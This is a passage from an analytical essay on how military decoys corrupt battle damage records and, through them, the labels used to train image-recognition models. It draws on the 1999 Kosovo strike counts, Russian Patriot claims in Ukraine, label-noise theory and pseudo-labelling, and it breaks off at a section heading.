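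*Disjointed War* is sceptical of large-scale removal. The ground team found no drag marks, although the head of the review, Brigadier General John Corley, had told reporters of "extensive evidence" that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment. RAND's researchers also doubted that an army under constant air attack, with few heavy transporters, would risk them for scrap. They considered it unlikely that NATO had completely destroyed many vehicles, and thought that some bombs had missed while others had done damage that crews could repair on the spot. (The US Army had a stake in this debate as well, since a poor result for air power strengthened the case for ground forces.)

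Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms control agreement can't be a complete record of its tank losses. They list 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a drop of nine, but the ground team saw 14 wrecked tanks. RAND's researchers doubted the declarations' accuracy and noted that holdings can change for reasons other than combat.

Where no wreck remained, the pilot might have destroyed a tank that someone later towed away, damaged one that drove off, missed, or burned a decoy. Haun recalls that pilots suspected a decoy when a target disappeared after a hit. An analyst looking at a satellite picture of the empty field a week later would not be able to tell whether the target had been a decoy or a tank that was towed away.

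### Twenty-five decoys

NATO's review found that pilots had struck 25 decoys. *True Blue* compares this with 1,102 validated strikes, a share of 2.3 per cent. Air Force Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* (2000) compares the same 25 with 974 validated hits and calls the share insignificant. The 974 is the sum of NATO's totals for tanks, personnel carriers, artillery and other military vehicles. The 1,102 presumably also includes the decoys and some repeated strikes.

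Both percentages probably understate how often pilots mistook decoys for real targets. They count only recognised decoys, and about half of all mission reports remained unconfirmed, with an unknown number of decoys among them. The share of decoys was also higher than average among tank claims. Of the 102 tank claims that NATO traced to a separate object, nine (about 9 per cent) were decoys. In 2010, unexploded bombs kept Haun from visiting the areas away from the main roads where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

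The Independent, retelling Newsweek's story, describes fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, and a bridge of plastic sheeting 300 metres from the real one that pilots "destroyed" many times. Repeated strikes on a decoy need not inflate a damage count. NATO merged hits on vehicles that lay close together so that a tank reported twice would not be counted twice. But each attack on a log tank produces its own film from its own angle, and unless somebody marks the object as fake, every film can enter a training set as another example of a tank.

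### When two sources amount to one

The September review counted a strike as a success only if the pilot's mission report and at least one other source supported it. The reviewers accepted 15 types of source, including cockpit video, findings on the ground, intelligence reports, images taken after the strike and statements by forward air controllers, who direct other pilots to their targets. This rule removed about half of the pilots' claims.

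RAND describes a "successful strike" as one in which an aircraft dropped its weapons on what *appeared* to be a valid target, as confirmed by two sources. This did not necessarily establish what the pilots had hit, because a dummy tank also appears to be a valid target until someone recognizes it as a dummy.

In Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), John Barry of Newsweek argued over the second sources with Stephen Aubin, who had defended the Air Force's figures. They agreed that 55 per cent of the validated strikes had only one source besides the pilot. Barry wrote that in just over four in ten of these cases, that source was a flash seen by an infrared warning satellite. If so, more than a fifth of all validated strikes rested on the pilot's word and proof that a bomb had gone off. Aubin replied that the second source in the 55 per cent was strong enough to remove all doubt, but he didn't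 mention the flashes. Since the likelihood ratio of a flash is about 1, Barry's argument is stronger, at least on the question of what was hit.

Two sources are independent here if a decoy that fools one is no more likely than any other decoy to fool the second. Suppose a decoy fools a pilot half the time. If it also fools an independent source half the time, both will accept it in a quarter of cases. Cockpit video from the same aircraft shows the same side of the same object from the same height, so a decoy that fooled the pilot will usually fool whoever watches the video, and both will accept it in nearly half of cases. With the satellite flash as the second source, the share is exactly half, because the flash never contradicts the pilot's report. An intelligence report can also be less independent than it looks if its author took the identification from the pilot.

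Inspecting the wreck in person is the strongest second check on a damage assessment, though a radar image from before the strike might be almost as good. The review's label "validated" covers all of these sources, so a developer who received only that label couldn't tell whether an officer had inspected the wreck or a sensor had recorded an infrared flash.

A strike can be validated without anyone identifying the object it hit, as the artillery counts show. Barry reports that NATO pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, and that NATO's analysis centre thought the pilots might have hit 341 at most. The ground team left these positions out because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that they had contained any guns. Some may have held guns, some dummies and some nothing. Yet the September total included 389 artillery pieces and mortars, and Aubin's reply doesn't address this either.

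Area bombing left even less evidence to check. After B-52s bombed Yugoslav troops near Mount Pastrik, a pilot told the September press conference that "quite a few vehicles were destroyed". The ground team searched the area and found no wrecks or fragments.

Later work for the Pentagon, *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005), found other weaknesses in the process. In a large 2002 exercise in South Korea, analysts relied almost entirely on imagery, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other kinds of sensor and source. A second image is a weak check on a decoy built to look real in imagery. Many assessment team members also arrived untrained, both in this exercise and in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

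Diehl and Sloan also note that commanders increasingly accepted a computer model's prediction of the damage from a precision weapon instead of waiting for an assessment. The file may then record a launcher as destroyed although nobody has looked at the site. Parts of the assessment also sat in separate, unlinked databases, so a correction in one might never have reached the others.

### More Patriots than Ukraine had

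The Patriot is an American air defence system and one of the few weapons Ukraine has that can stop ballistic missiles. Two US Army officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that by May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five of Ukraine's Patriot systems. Later that year, the officers report, Russian officials claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots.

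The officers take this as proof that Ukraine's decoys work. Decoys probably do explain some of the claims, and they may also explain Russia's earlier claims to have hit more HIMARS launchers than Ukraine owned. But a battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers, so an official who counts each burnt launcher as a "system" can reach a total of ten without being deceived or lying. Russia's strikes may also have missed, or the ministry may have invented successes. The two officers were serving with the American mission that supports Ukraine, and they want the US Army to buy its own decoys.

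Ukrainian decoys are made of painted wood and metal with parts from broken equipment, which is convincing enough in low-resolution video from a cheap drone at altitude. A team stays nearby and moves the fake radar and launchers around, as a real crew would. After a strike, people come out to tend the decoy, which gives the Russians false confidence in their assessment. This staged response is aimed at the damage assessment itself. To an analyst, the arrival of a recovery truck seems to confirm the hit independently.

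Close review of the attack video sometimes reveals a decoy, for example by showing a generator of the wrong type or a wooden interceptor missile. The total number of recorded kills can also reveal errors. If an army has recorded ten systems destroyed when the enemy had only seven, and the enemy is still firing one, some of the records must be wrong. The third phase of an assessment can reveal this kind of contradiction, but the contradiction doesn't show which strikes hit decoys, and a training set needs a correct label for each strike.

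A public claim may also differ from the internal record. Ministries announce kills to encourage their own side and discourage the other, and Russian analysts may have recorded some of these strikes as "decoy" or "unconfirmed" even as the ministry publicly claimed them as kills. Only the internal record is likely to become a label. The Patriot claims are therefore evidence that Russia had an opportunity to mislabel decoys, but much weaker evidence that any Russian dataset contains such errors. Kosovo is unusual because some of the internal figures became public.

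### How damage datasets handle identity

xBD, the best-known public dataset for automated damage assessment, covers damage from natural disasters, not weapons. Researchers released it in 2019, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit built a competition around it. It contains satellite images from before and after each disaster, with more than 850,000 buildings outlined. Annotators drew the outlines on the earlier image, copied them to the later one and gave each building one of four grades, from "no damage" to "destroyed". A model trained on these labeled pairs learns to find buildings and grade their damage.

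xBD needs no check against decoys, since nobody builds fake houses to mislead a hurricane. But its order of work is the same as in a military assessment. Someone decides what the object is from the first picture, and the second picture serves only to grade the damage. If a developer used this recipe for launchers, a dummy would keep the name it got before the strike.

BRIGHT, a 2025 dataset, covers explosions and armed conflict as well as natural disasters. It pairs an optical image from before the event with a radar image from after it. Radar works through cloud and smoke, which makes the assessment faster. Radar could in principle also help identify decoys, but BRIGHT's radar images are taken only after the event, when the object may already be debris. In the same year, Olivier Dietrich and colleagues published a tool that maps war damage to buildings across Ukraine from a series of radar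 images. It was trained on damage that analysts at the United Nations Satellite Centre had marked on sharper images. Such labels are reasonably safe for apartment blocks, whose identity is rarely in doubt, but that does not make them safe for launchers, which an opponent has good reason to fake.

A Ukrainian system comes much closer to producing labels for military targets. Drone units film their strikes and submit the videos, reviewers check them, and the units earn points that they can spend on drones and other equipment. In 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. To award the points, a reviewer has to decide what the target was and what happened to it. Each approved claim therefore links a video to labels for the target's identity and damage, and the military could use the labeled videos for training.

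Attack drone video is usually better evidence than NATO had in 1999. When Haun fired a Maverick missile, the picture from its seeker cut out as the missile left the aircraft. An attack drone can transmit until it is a few metres from the target, close enough to show wood grain or a missing engine. The reviewers are also separate from the crew that wants the points.

That separation protects against exaggeration and double claims, but less against honest mistakes, because the reviewer works from the crew's own footage. Jamming or signal loss often breaks up the picture in the last second, and footage of a strike from higher up may show only smoke. The points also give crews a reason to submit a doubtful tank as a tank and let the reviewer object. How well the system filters out dummies depends on what reviewers do when the video is unclear. They should catch many dummies if they can reject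 the claim or ask for another flight over the wreck. But if a visible hit on something tank-shaped is enough, the review has the same weakness as NATO's two-source rule.

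## How does label noise from deception differ from random noise?

A few dozen decoys labeled as launchers could matter even in a training set with millions of labels, because a good decoy leads to the same wrong label each time. The mislabeled objects look alike, so a model can learn the wrong label as easily as a correct one. Random errors are less harmful because they are spread across many labels and largely cancel out, leaving the correct label as the most common one for each kind of image. In some experiments, image-recognition models have learned well from data in which most of the labels were wrong, but the researchers had scattered those errors more or less at random.

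### The standard models of label noise

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching travellers and recording who had contraband. The official sometimes misses contraband, or blames a traveller for something another person hid in their luggage. In the simplest model, random classification noise, every traveller has the same chance of being recorded wrongly, and each mistake is independent of the others.

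Suppose a rule for spotting smugglers is wrong about a share d of all travellers, and a share r of the official's records are wrong. The rule then disagrees with the records at the rate

r + d(1 − 2r)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share r of the records. As long as r is below one half, every other rule disagrees with more of them. With enough records, the official can therefore find the correct rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements. If 40 per cent of the records are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40 per cent of them, and a rule that is wrong about 10 per cent of travellers disagrees with 42 per cent. Noise makes the difference this small, so the official needs many records to detect it. At r = ½ the difference disappears, and the records can't help the official choose.

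(Smugglers are an odd example for this model, because real smugglers try to look like ordinary travellers.)

In class-conditional noise, each class can have its own error rate, so labellers may mistake trucks for launchers more often than launchers for trucks. Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, adjusted the training penalty to allow for such errors and got over 88 per cent accuracy on an artificial dataset in which 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. But the error rate for a whole class can be far lower than the rate for the decoys within it. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 objects that are not launchers, 60 of them decoys, and analysts label 30 of the decoys "launcher". The error rate is 50 per cent for the decoys but only 0.3 per cent for the class, so a method that corrects for the class rate will change almost nothing.

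In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the particular image. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give every image two error rates, one if the object belongs to the class and one if it doesn't. A blurred image can then have a higher error rate than a sharp one, and a convincing dummy a higher rate than a crude one.

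None of these models includes an adversary. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant added one in 1985, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much damage it can do. In their model, each example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary who can supply anything, knows what the learner is trying to learn and has unlimited computing power. Angluin and Laird report that, for a very wide range of problems, no method can reliably get its error rate down to 5 per cent if the adversary controls 5 per cent of the examples. With random noise, a learner can cope with any rate of wrong labels below 50 per cent.

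Kearns and Li also mention a stronger adversary, who can alter a fixed share of the finished dataset in any way. Nader Bshouty and colleagues studied this interference in 2002 and called it "nasty" noise.

### A deceiver with plywood

Errors from decoys are instance-dependent, and an adversary causes them. But someone who builds a dummy launcher has much less power than the adversary in Kearns and Li's malicious error model. The builder can't write labels or see the training set, has to make a physical object, and can't be sure the analyst will fall for it. The model therefore gives a worst case, and a real opponent will usually do less damage with the same number of decoys.

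Decoys are worse than malicious noise in one way, though, because they are also present when the army uses its trained model. In Kearns and Li's model, the adversary interferes only with training, and the learner is tested on genuine examples. The army's model has to classify the same decoys it has learned to get wrong.

Deception also mostly produces errors in one direction, because opponents build dummies so that analysts will label them "launcher". Camouflage and suspicious analysts can cause the opposite error, as with the hidden Russian guns. Much of the theory of random noise assumes that errors in the two directions balance, and its most reassuring results depend on this assumption.

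### When more data teaches the wrong answer

Let h now be the true probability that an object with certain visible features is a real launcher, rather than the analysts' hit rate. It might be close to 1 for an object with a warm engine and fresh tracks, and is close to 0 for one with a visible plywood edge. A model trained with the −log p penalty gets the lowest average penalty when its probability equals the share of such objects that labellers called "launcher". Given enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns that share, even if it differs from h.

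Suppose first that labellers make symmetric errors. They mistake launchers for decoys and decoys for launchers at the same rate r. The share of "launcher" labels is then

(1 − r)h + r(1 − h) = (1 − 2r)h + r

The share of "launcher" labels minus one half is (1 − 2r)(h − ½). If r is below one half, the share is therefore above one half exactly when h is. With r = 0.3, an object that is 90 per cent likely to be real gets the label "launcher" 66 per cent of the time. The model is less confident than it should be, but its best guess is still right.

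Now suppose that labellers recognise every real launcher, but call a share r of the decoys real. The share of "launcher" labels becomes

h + (1 − h)r

For a recognisable decoy, h is close to 0, so this probability is about r. If labellers call 70 per cent of such decoys launchers, the model learns to assign them a 70 per cent probability of being launchers.

The table shows how high h has to be before the model's best guess is "launcher".

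| Error rate r | Symmetric errors | One-way errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above 50% | Above 44% |
| 30% | Above 50% | Above 29% |
| 40% | Above 50% | Above 17% |
| 60% | Below 50% (guesses are reversed) | Any value |

More data makes a model more likely to be wrong about a decoy that fools labellers more than half the time. Suppose a model follows the majority of the labels for one type of recognisable decoy. If labellers are wrong 40 per cent of the time, the probability that the majority is wrong is 32 per cent with 5 labels and only 2 per cent with 101. If they are wrong 60 per cent of the time, these probabilities are 68 and 98 per cent.

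If analysts independently mislabel 30 per cent of the decoys of some type as real launchers, a model trained on enough of their labels can still recognise all of those decoys, and so do better than the analysts. The model reliably learns the wrong answer only if the decoys fool analysts more than half the time, at least when analysts label all real launchers correctly.

A decoy can be recognisable and still fool most labellers. The labeller may have worked in a hurry or from a single blurred image, while the model trains on a sharper one of the same object. Or the dummies may share a small flaw, such as axles slightly too close together, that nobody has learned to look for. The model could use that flaw to tell dummies from launchers, but training doesn't teach it to do so when most of the dummies are labelled as launchers.

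Menon and colleagues derived a general formula that covers both kinds of error. They also proved that the best possible classifier stays the same if, for each image, the error rates in the two directions are equal and below one half, even if the rates differ between images. One-way errors do not meet this condition because their two rates are unequal.

If every decoy had the same chance, r, of being labelled real, a developer who knew r could correct for it by raising the model's decision threshold. With r = 0.7, an object is more likely real than fake when the model gives it more than 85 per cent. But good decoys fool labellers more often than bad ones. Suppose one type of object is real only 10 per cent of the time, but its decoys fool labellers 90 per cent of the time. The model will give it 91 per cent. Another type is real 80 per cent of the time and its decoys fool labellers 20 per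 cent of the time, so the model will give it 84 per cent. The model now ranks the likely fake above the likely launcher, so any threshold that accepts the launcher also accepts the fake.

In the earlier example, the trusting analysts accepted half of the decoys, so a model trained on their labels would classify clear launchers correctly but be uncertain about recognisable decoys. The stricter analysts missed half of the real launchers. An army may not prefer the model trained on their labels, which would classify decoys correctly but be uncertain about launchers that are plainly real.

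### Decoys that look the same in the data

When a decoy produces the same pixels as a real launcher, as some do, even perfect labels can't teach a model to tell them apart. The model can only learn how often objects that look like this are real.

Suppose that out of 100 such objects, 40 are launchers and 60 are dummies, so h = 0.4. With perfect labels, the model would learn to give each object a 40 per cent probability of being real, which is the best estimate possible from that image alone. Now suppose that labellers, who have information besides the image, recognise all the launchers but call 70 per cent of the dummies real. The dataset then has 40 correct and 42 false "launcher" labels, and the model learns to give each object an 82 per cent probability of being real.

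The harm here is false confidence. A commander who fires at ten of these objects expects to destroy about eight launchers but destroys four. The commander might have sent a drone for a closer look first if the reported confidence had been an accurate 40 per cent, but at 82 per cent that may seem like a waste of time.

A developer can rearrange the formula from Menon and colleagues to recover h, the share of dummies labelled "launcher", from the labels. If r, the share of objects that are real launchers, is 0.7 and 82 per cent of the labels are "launcher", then h is (0.82 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.4. But the developer needs to know r and can't work it out from the labels alone. The same 82 per cent could also mean that 82 per cent of the objects are real and labellers fell for none of the dummies, or that 10 per cent are real and labellers fell for 80 per cent of the dummies. The developer would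 have to find out what some of the objects really were.

The problem is worse when labellers have only the image, because they can't tell launchers from dummies and so call both "launcher" equally often. If they do so 90 per cent of the time, the model learns to predict "launcher" with 90 per cent probability, regardless of how many of the objects are real. In Menon and colleagues' terms, the two error rates add up to 1, so the label reflects only the labellers' habits and contains no information about whether the object is real.

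Whether a decoy is recognisable also depends on the sensor. If a developer adds radar images to a dataset but keeps the labels that analysts made from photographs, dummies that stand out on radar still carry the label "launcher". Training on those labels teaches the model to ignore radar differences that could have helped it tell the dummies from real launchers.

### Five labellers, one dummy

A common remedy for careless labelling is to show each image to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose five labellers each get 10 per cent of images wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err on the same image, which has the probability

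10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

If five labellers each err independently 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 0.9 per cent. If a decoy fools each of them with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives an error rate of 84 per cent, which is worse than relying on one labeller. With eleven labellers, the majority would be wrong 92 per cent of the time.

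A labeller's average accuracy isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies. If one object in seven in a dataset is such a decoy and the labellers make no other mistakes, each labeller is again wrong about 10 per cent of the time. But the majority is wrong for 12 per cent of the objects, compared with 0.9 per cent when the errors were independent.

The 84 per cent figure holds only if each labeller has an independent chance of seeing through the dummy. In practice the labellers look at the same pixels and have often had the same training. If 70 per cent of the dummies fool everyone and the other 30 per cent fool nobody, the majority would be wrong for 70 per cent of the dummies rather than 84 per cent. But all five labellers would agree every time, so a supervisor who checks only disputed images would never look at a dummy. With independent chances, all five would be fooled only 17 per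 cent of the time.

People often make the same mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as ship, truck and frog. Three workers labelled each image. Individual workers were wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was wrong 9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the vote would have been wrong only about 6 per cent of the time.

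The images on which all three workers agreed show this more clearly. The three gave the same label to 60.27 per cent of the images, but all three were right about only 59.79 per cent. So they agreed on the same wrong label for about 240 images, whereas independent, evenly spread errors would have produced only three or four such cases.

Mistakes also cluster by type of decoy. Suppose an opponent uses ten decoy designs, each with a 30 per cent chance of fooling an analyst. If analysts judge each image independently, about 30 per cent of the labels for each design are wrong, and a model with enough images learns the right answer for all ten. But an analyst who has decided that a certain shape is a launcher will probably label the next one the same way, and colleagues may look up the earlier record. If every later label repeats the first judgement, about three designs are always labelled wrongly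 and the other seven correctly. The error rate across the dataset is still 30 per cent, but the model now learns the wrong answer for three designs.

Errors can also cluster by location. If analysts expect launchers in a certain wood and label every dummy there as a real launcher, the images of those dummies will all have the same wrong label and show the same trees.

Labels made before analysts discover a decoy can also outnumber the more accurate ones made afterwards. Suppose a new dummy launcher fools analysts 80 per cent of the time until someone films one up close, and 10 per cent of the time after that, so the opponent soon stops using it. If the files contain 80 images from before the discovery and 20 from after, 66 of the 100 labels are wrong. A model trained on all of them still learns to classify the dummy as a launcher, although analysts can now usually recognise it. An opponent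 presumably keeps building the designs that work and drops the others, so the files will tend to fill up with images of the most successful decoys.

### What training experiments have found

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how random label errors affect neural networks. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The network still identified more than 90 per cent of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every correct one, accuracy was 85 per cent.

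If a set of digit images has 100 random labels for every correct one, a model can still learn the digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels for images of a seven, about 11 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the other digits. With thousands of images, that small lead is enough for the model to learn the right answer.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured errors, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one and directing a growing share of the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform errors until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. They stopped when the two were equally frequent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can stay accurate despite moderately successful decoys, but it provides no evidence about decoys that fool most labellers, because those make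 the wrong label more common than the right one. The researchers also state that they modelled errors as a random process rather than as the work of an adversary, and their errors never depended on the image itself.

The results also depend on having enough clean labels. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Handwritten digits are easy to collect, but an army may have only a few dozen images of an enemy launcher that someone has confirmed on the ground.

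How much label noise a model can tolerate depends largely on how the errors are spread across the wrong classes. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated the noise levels at which accuracy collapses in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, accuracy collapses when about 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. If all errors for a class go to one other class, it collapses at 50 per cent. Decoy errors are of the second kind, because a dummy launcher nearly always gets the label "launcher".

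They then tested errors that depend on the image. In artificial data with up to ten overlapping groups of points, they mainly mislabelled the points that most clearly belonged to their own group. Accuracy fell significantly when only 10 or 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, because the errors were concentrated enough to create a false boundary between groups. Recognisable decoys labelled "launcher" resemble these points, since their features clearly indicate a different class from their label. The pattern was similar in five dimensions instead of two, but the difference from class-dependent errors seemed to shrink as the number of groups grew.

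On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller and less consistent. In one comparison, 40 per cent of the labels were wrong and the errors went to the two most similar classes. A training method called MixUp reached 86 per cent accuracy when the errors depended only on the class, and 78 per cent when they depended on the image. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the gap was less than one percentage point. In some other settings, the image-dependent errors did less harm than the class-dependent ones.

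Wei and colleagues studied errors that people had actually made. They sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and found that workers' mistakes differed between groups far more than chance could explain. They then made an artificial set of errors that kept the overall rate of each mistake, such as labelling trucks as cars, but assigned the errors to random images within each class. Ordinary training gave an accuracy 4 to 6 percentage points lower with the human errors than with the artificial ones. The gap was 9 points in a harder version that used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one.

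They suggest that people make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, and that a network memorises such mistakes more easily than random ones. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that an honest mistake about a confusing image does more damage than a random slip. A decoy is a confusing image that somebody made on purpose. The support has limits, however. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was only about one point, and several newer training methods nearly closed it on CIFAR-10. One of them did slightly better with the human errors. (Some of these methods let the model replace doubtful labels with its own, which has a risk of its own, because, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found, it can leave many wrong labels uncorrected and add new errors.)

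Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise* how a model can do so well on data with so many human errors. They measure the signal in an image's labels, which is how much the labels reveal about the truth. With two classes, they subtract one half from the share of "launcher" labels, then divide by the true probability of a launcher minus one half. For a recognisable decoy that fools 30 per cent of labellers, the signal is (0.3 − 0.5) / (0 − 0.5) = 0.4. Most of the labels are still correct, but the model needs about six times as many as it would with perfect labels. If the decoy fools half the labellers or more, the signal is zero.

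They prove that images with no signal limit how well any method can do when trained on the noisy labels alone. With two classes, any such method will, in the worst case, make extra errors on at least half of those images. They also prove that no method has a much better worst case than ignoring the noise and training as usual. A developer who wants to do better on decoys needs information from outside the labels or an assumption about how the errors arose.

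Zhu and colleagues then tested this on the harder version of Wei's labels, in which 40 per cent are wrong. They took a network that had learned to describe images without any labels and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, which reached nearly 96 per cent accuracy. They estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4 per cent of the images. For the other mislabelled images, correct labels on similar images outnumbered the wrong ones.

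That small figure comes from honest workers labelling ordinary pictures. An opponent can raise it by using decoys. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 launcher-like objects were decoys. If each decoy had fooled most analysts, the majority label would have been wrong for 60 per cent of the objects that a launcher detector most needs to classify correctly.

One large study seems to suggest the opposite. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared random label errors with errors from web searches. The researchers searched Google for the names of 100 everyday classes and 196 car models, and paid people to check whether each image matched its search term. They then replaced between 0 and 80 per cent of the images in two standard training sets with images that didn't match. They also made sets with the same shares of random errors.

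The web errors did less harm than the random ones. With networks trained from scratch, average accuracy on the car models was 78 per cent with web errors and 54 per cent with random errors. On the everyday classes it was 65 and 58 per cent. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the wrong pictures resembled the right ones. A network still learns something about a car from a photograph of a similar one. The web errors were also harder to counteract. The researchers' own training method raised accuracy on the everyday classes by about 13 points with random errors, but by only 2 points with web errors.

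Of these experiments, this one comes closest to how a decoy enters a dataset. The mislabeled images often showed objects that were not on the class list, labeled as something they resembled, just as a decoy gets labeled "missile launcher". The finding might mean that decoys are fairly harmless to a model whose only job is to find real launchers. A good decoy has the right outline and length, so extra examples of that shape could even help a detector notice launchers it would otherwise have missed.

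But the researchers tested their networks only on genuine members of each class, with none of the lookalikes that an opponent would deploy. A network that gave every similar car the same label could still score well on their test. Similarly, a detector trained on mislabelled dummies could find nearly every real launcher in a test and still flag every dummy as well. To measure that error, a developer needs test images of dummies that are correctly labelled as dummies.

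## When does pseudo-labelling multiply a mislabelled decoy?

An opponent normally has to fool an analyst again to get another decoy labelled as a launcher. With pseudo-labelling, a model trained on 50 mislabelled decoys can put the same wrong label on thousands more in an archive that no analyst has looked at. This doesn't always happen, and under some conditions pseudo-labelling corrects wrong labels. The outcome depends mostly on how consistently people mislabelled the decoys and how many decoys the archive holds.

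### The self-training loop

The simplest way to use pseudo-labels is self-training, an idea from the 1960s. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes the steps. A developer trains a model on a small labelled collection, the seed set, and the model then predicts a class for every unlabelled image. The developer adds the images with high-probability predictions to the training set, using the predicted class as the label, and retrains the model. The developer can repeat this while unlabelled images remain.

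The cut-off for "high probability" is the confidence threshold. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, sets this threshold at 0.95.

A confidence threshold is useful only if the predictions a model is sure of are usually right, and they often are. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) applied a 0.95 threshold to photographs of clouds, and the accepted pseudo-labels were much more accurate than the rejected predictions. But that model had learned from correct labels. Haghighi, Cruz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pseudo-Labeling Enhanced by Privileged Information* that a model fitted to wrong labels can't rely on its own confident predictions to improve. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) adds that errors are especially likely to build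 up when the unlabelled images differ from the seed set, as they probably will in a military archive, which covers new places, seasons and sensors.

### Large archives, few labels

Armed forces have a good reason to try pseudo-labelling. NGA's *NUDL one pager* advertises a catalogue of more than a million commercial satellite images on which approved partners can run their own algorithms, and labelling all of them by hand would be too expensive. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme to cut the number of labels needed to build a model by a factor of a million or more (DARPA's *Learning with Less Labeling*). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Efficient artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning models* (2018) reported that the agency expected some of the gain to come from semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data.

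The closest match to the loop described here is a research contract that ran in two phases between September 2020 and January 2024. Etegent Technologies, an Ohio company, proposed a system in which a trained detector finds objects in unlabelled overhead images and passes them to a semi-supervised classifier. Inknowvation's *Automated Learning from Unsupervised Repositories of Data (ALURD)* reproduces the proposal, which calls the need for automated labelling of overhead data "obvious". The entry doesn't name the funding agency, but the contract numbers start with HM0476, which appears to be an NGA prefix. Researchers have also tried pseudo-labels on military-style targets in radar images. *Progressive Multi-Level Alignments for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation SAR Target Recognition* (2024) starts with very few labelled examples of each target and adds the model's most confident predictions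 as training goes on.

So governments have paid for this research, but we can only infer that an operational system retrains on its own detections. NGA lists "exploring synthetic learning and labeling" among its objectives, without explaining what that includes. In March 2026 it asked companies for software that automatically detects and classifies features in imagery, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. Such software would produce labels in bulk, but the request doesn't establish that any model will be trained on them.

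### Fifty decoys in a seed set

Suppose a seed set has 500 launcher labels, and 50 of them (10 per cent) are on decoys of one design. The archive holds 4,000 real launchers and 2,000 decoys of the same design, all unlabelled. The threshold admits 70 per cent of the launchers and 90 per cent of the decoys, so the model adds 2,800 correct launcher labels and 1,800 false ones. The new training set has 5,100 launcher labels, of which 1,850 (36 per cent) are false. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them give quite different results:

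| Launchers and decoys in the archive | Launchers admitted | Decoys admitted | False labels in the new set | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 70% | 90% | 1,850 of 5,100 | 36% |
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 80% | 80% | 1,650 of 5,300 | 31% |
| 5,400 and 600 | 70% | 90% | 590 of 4,820 | 12% |
| 5,400 and 600 | 80% | 80% | 530 of 5,300 | 10% |
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 70% | 10% | 250 of 3,500 | 7% |

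The share of false labels rises from 10 to 36 per cent mostly because a third of the archive's launcher-like objects are decoys, compared with a tenth in the seed set. The threshold also accepts decoys at a higher rate than real launchers, but this adds only about five points. If the archive has the same 10 per cent of decoys as the seed set and the threshold accepts both at the same rate, the share stays at 10 per cent, although the number of false labels still grows more than tenfold, from 50 to 530. If the threshold excludes most of the decoys, self-training lowers the share of false labels.

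For R launchers and D decoys in the archive, with admission rates a and b respectively, the ratio of false to correct labels among the new ones is

(D / R) × (b / a)

The share of false launcher labels rises when the ratio of decoys to launchers among the new pseudo-labels is higher than in the seed set, where it is 50 to 450, or one to nine. With 2,000 decoys and 4,000 launchers in the unlabelled pool, the share falls only if the threshold admits decoys at less than about two ninths of the rate at which it admits launchers.

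An opponent decides how many decoys there are to photograph. A developer might build the seed set early in a war, or partly from vehicles on a test range, and then run the model on an archive of images taken after the opponent's decoy workshops have reached full production. The seed set's error rate would then be a poor guide to the archive's.

Repeating the loop on the same archive doesn't make the share of decoys among launcher labels grow forever. If later rounds admit everything the first one left out, the set ends up with 2,050 decoys among 6,500 launcher labels, or 32 per cent, slightly lower than after the first round. The false labels can keep multiplying only if new images of decoys keep arriving.

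### What gets over the threshold

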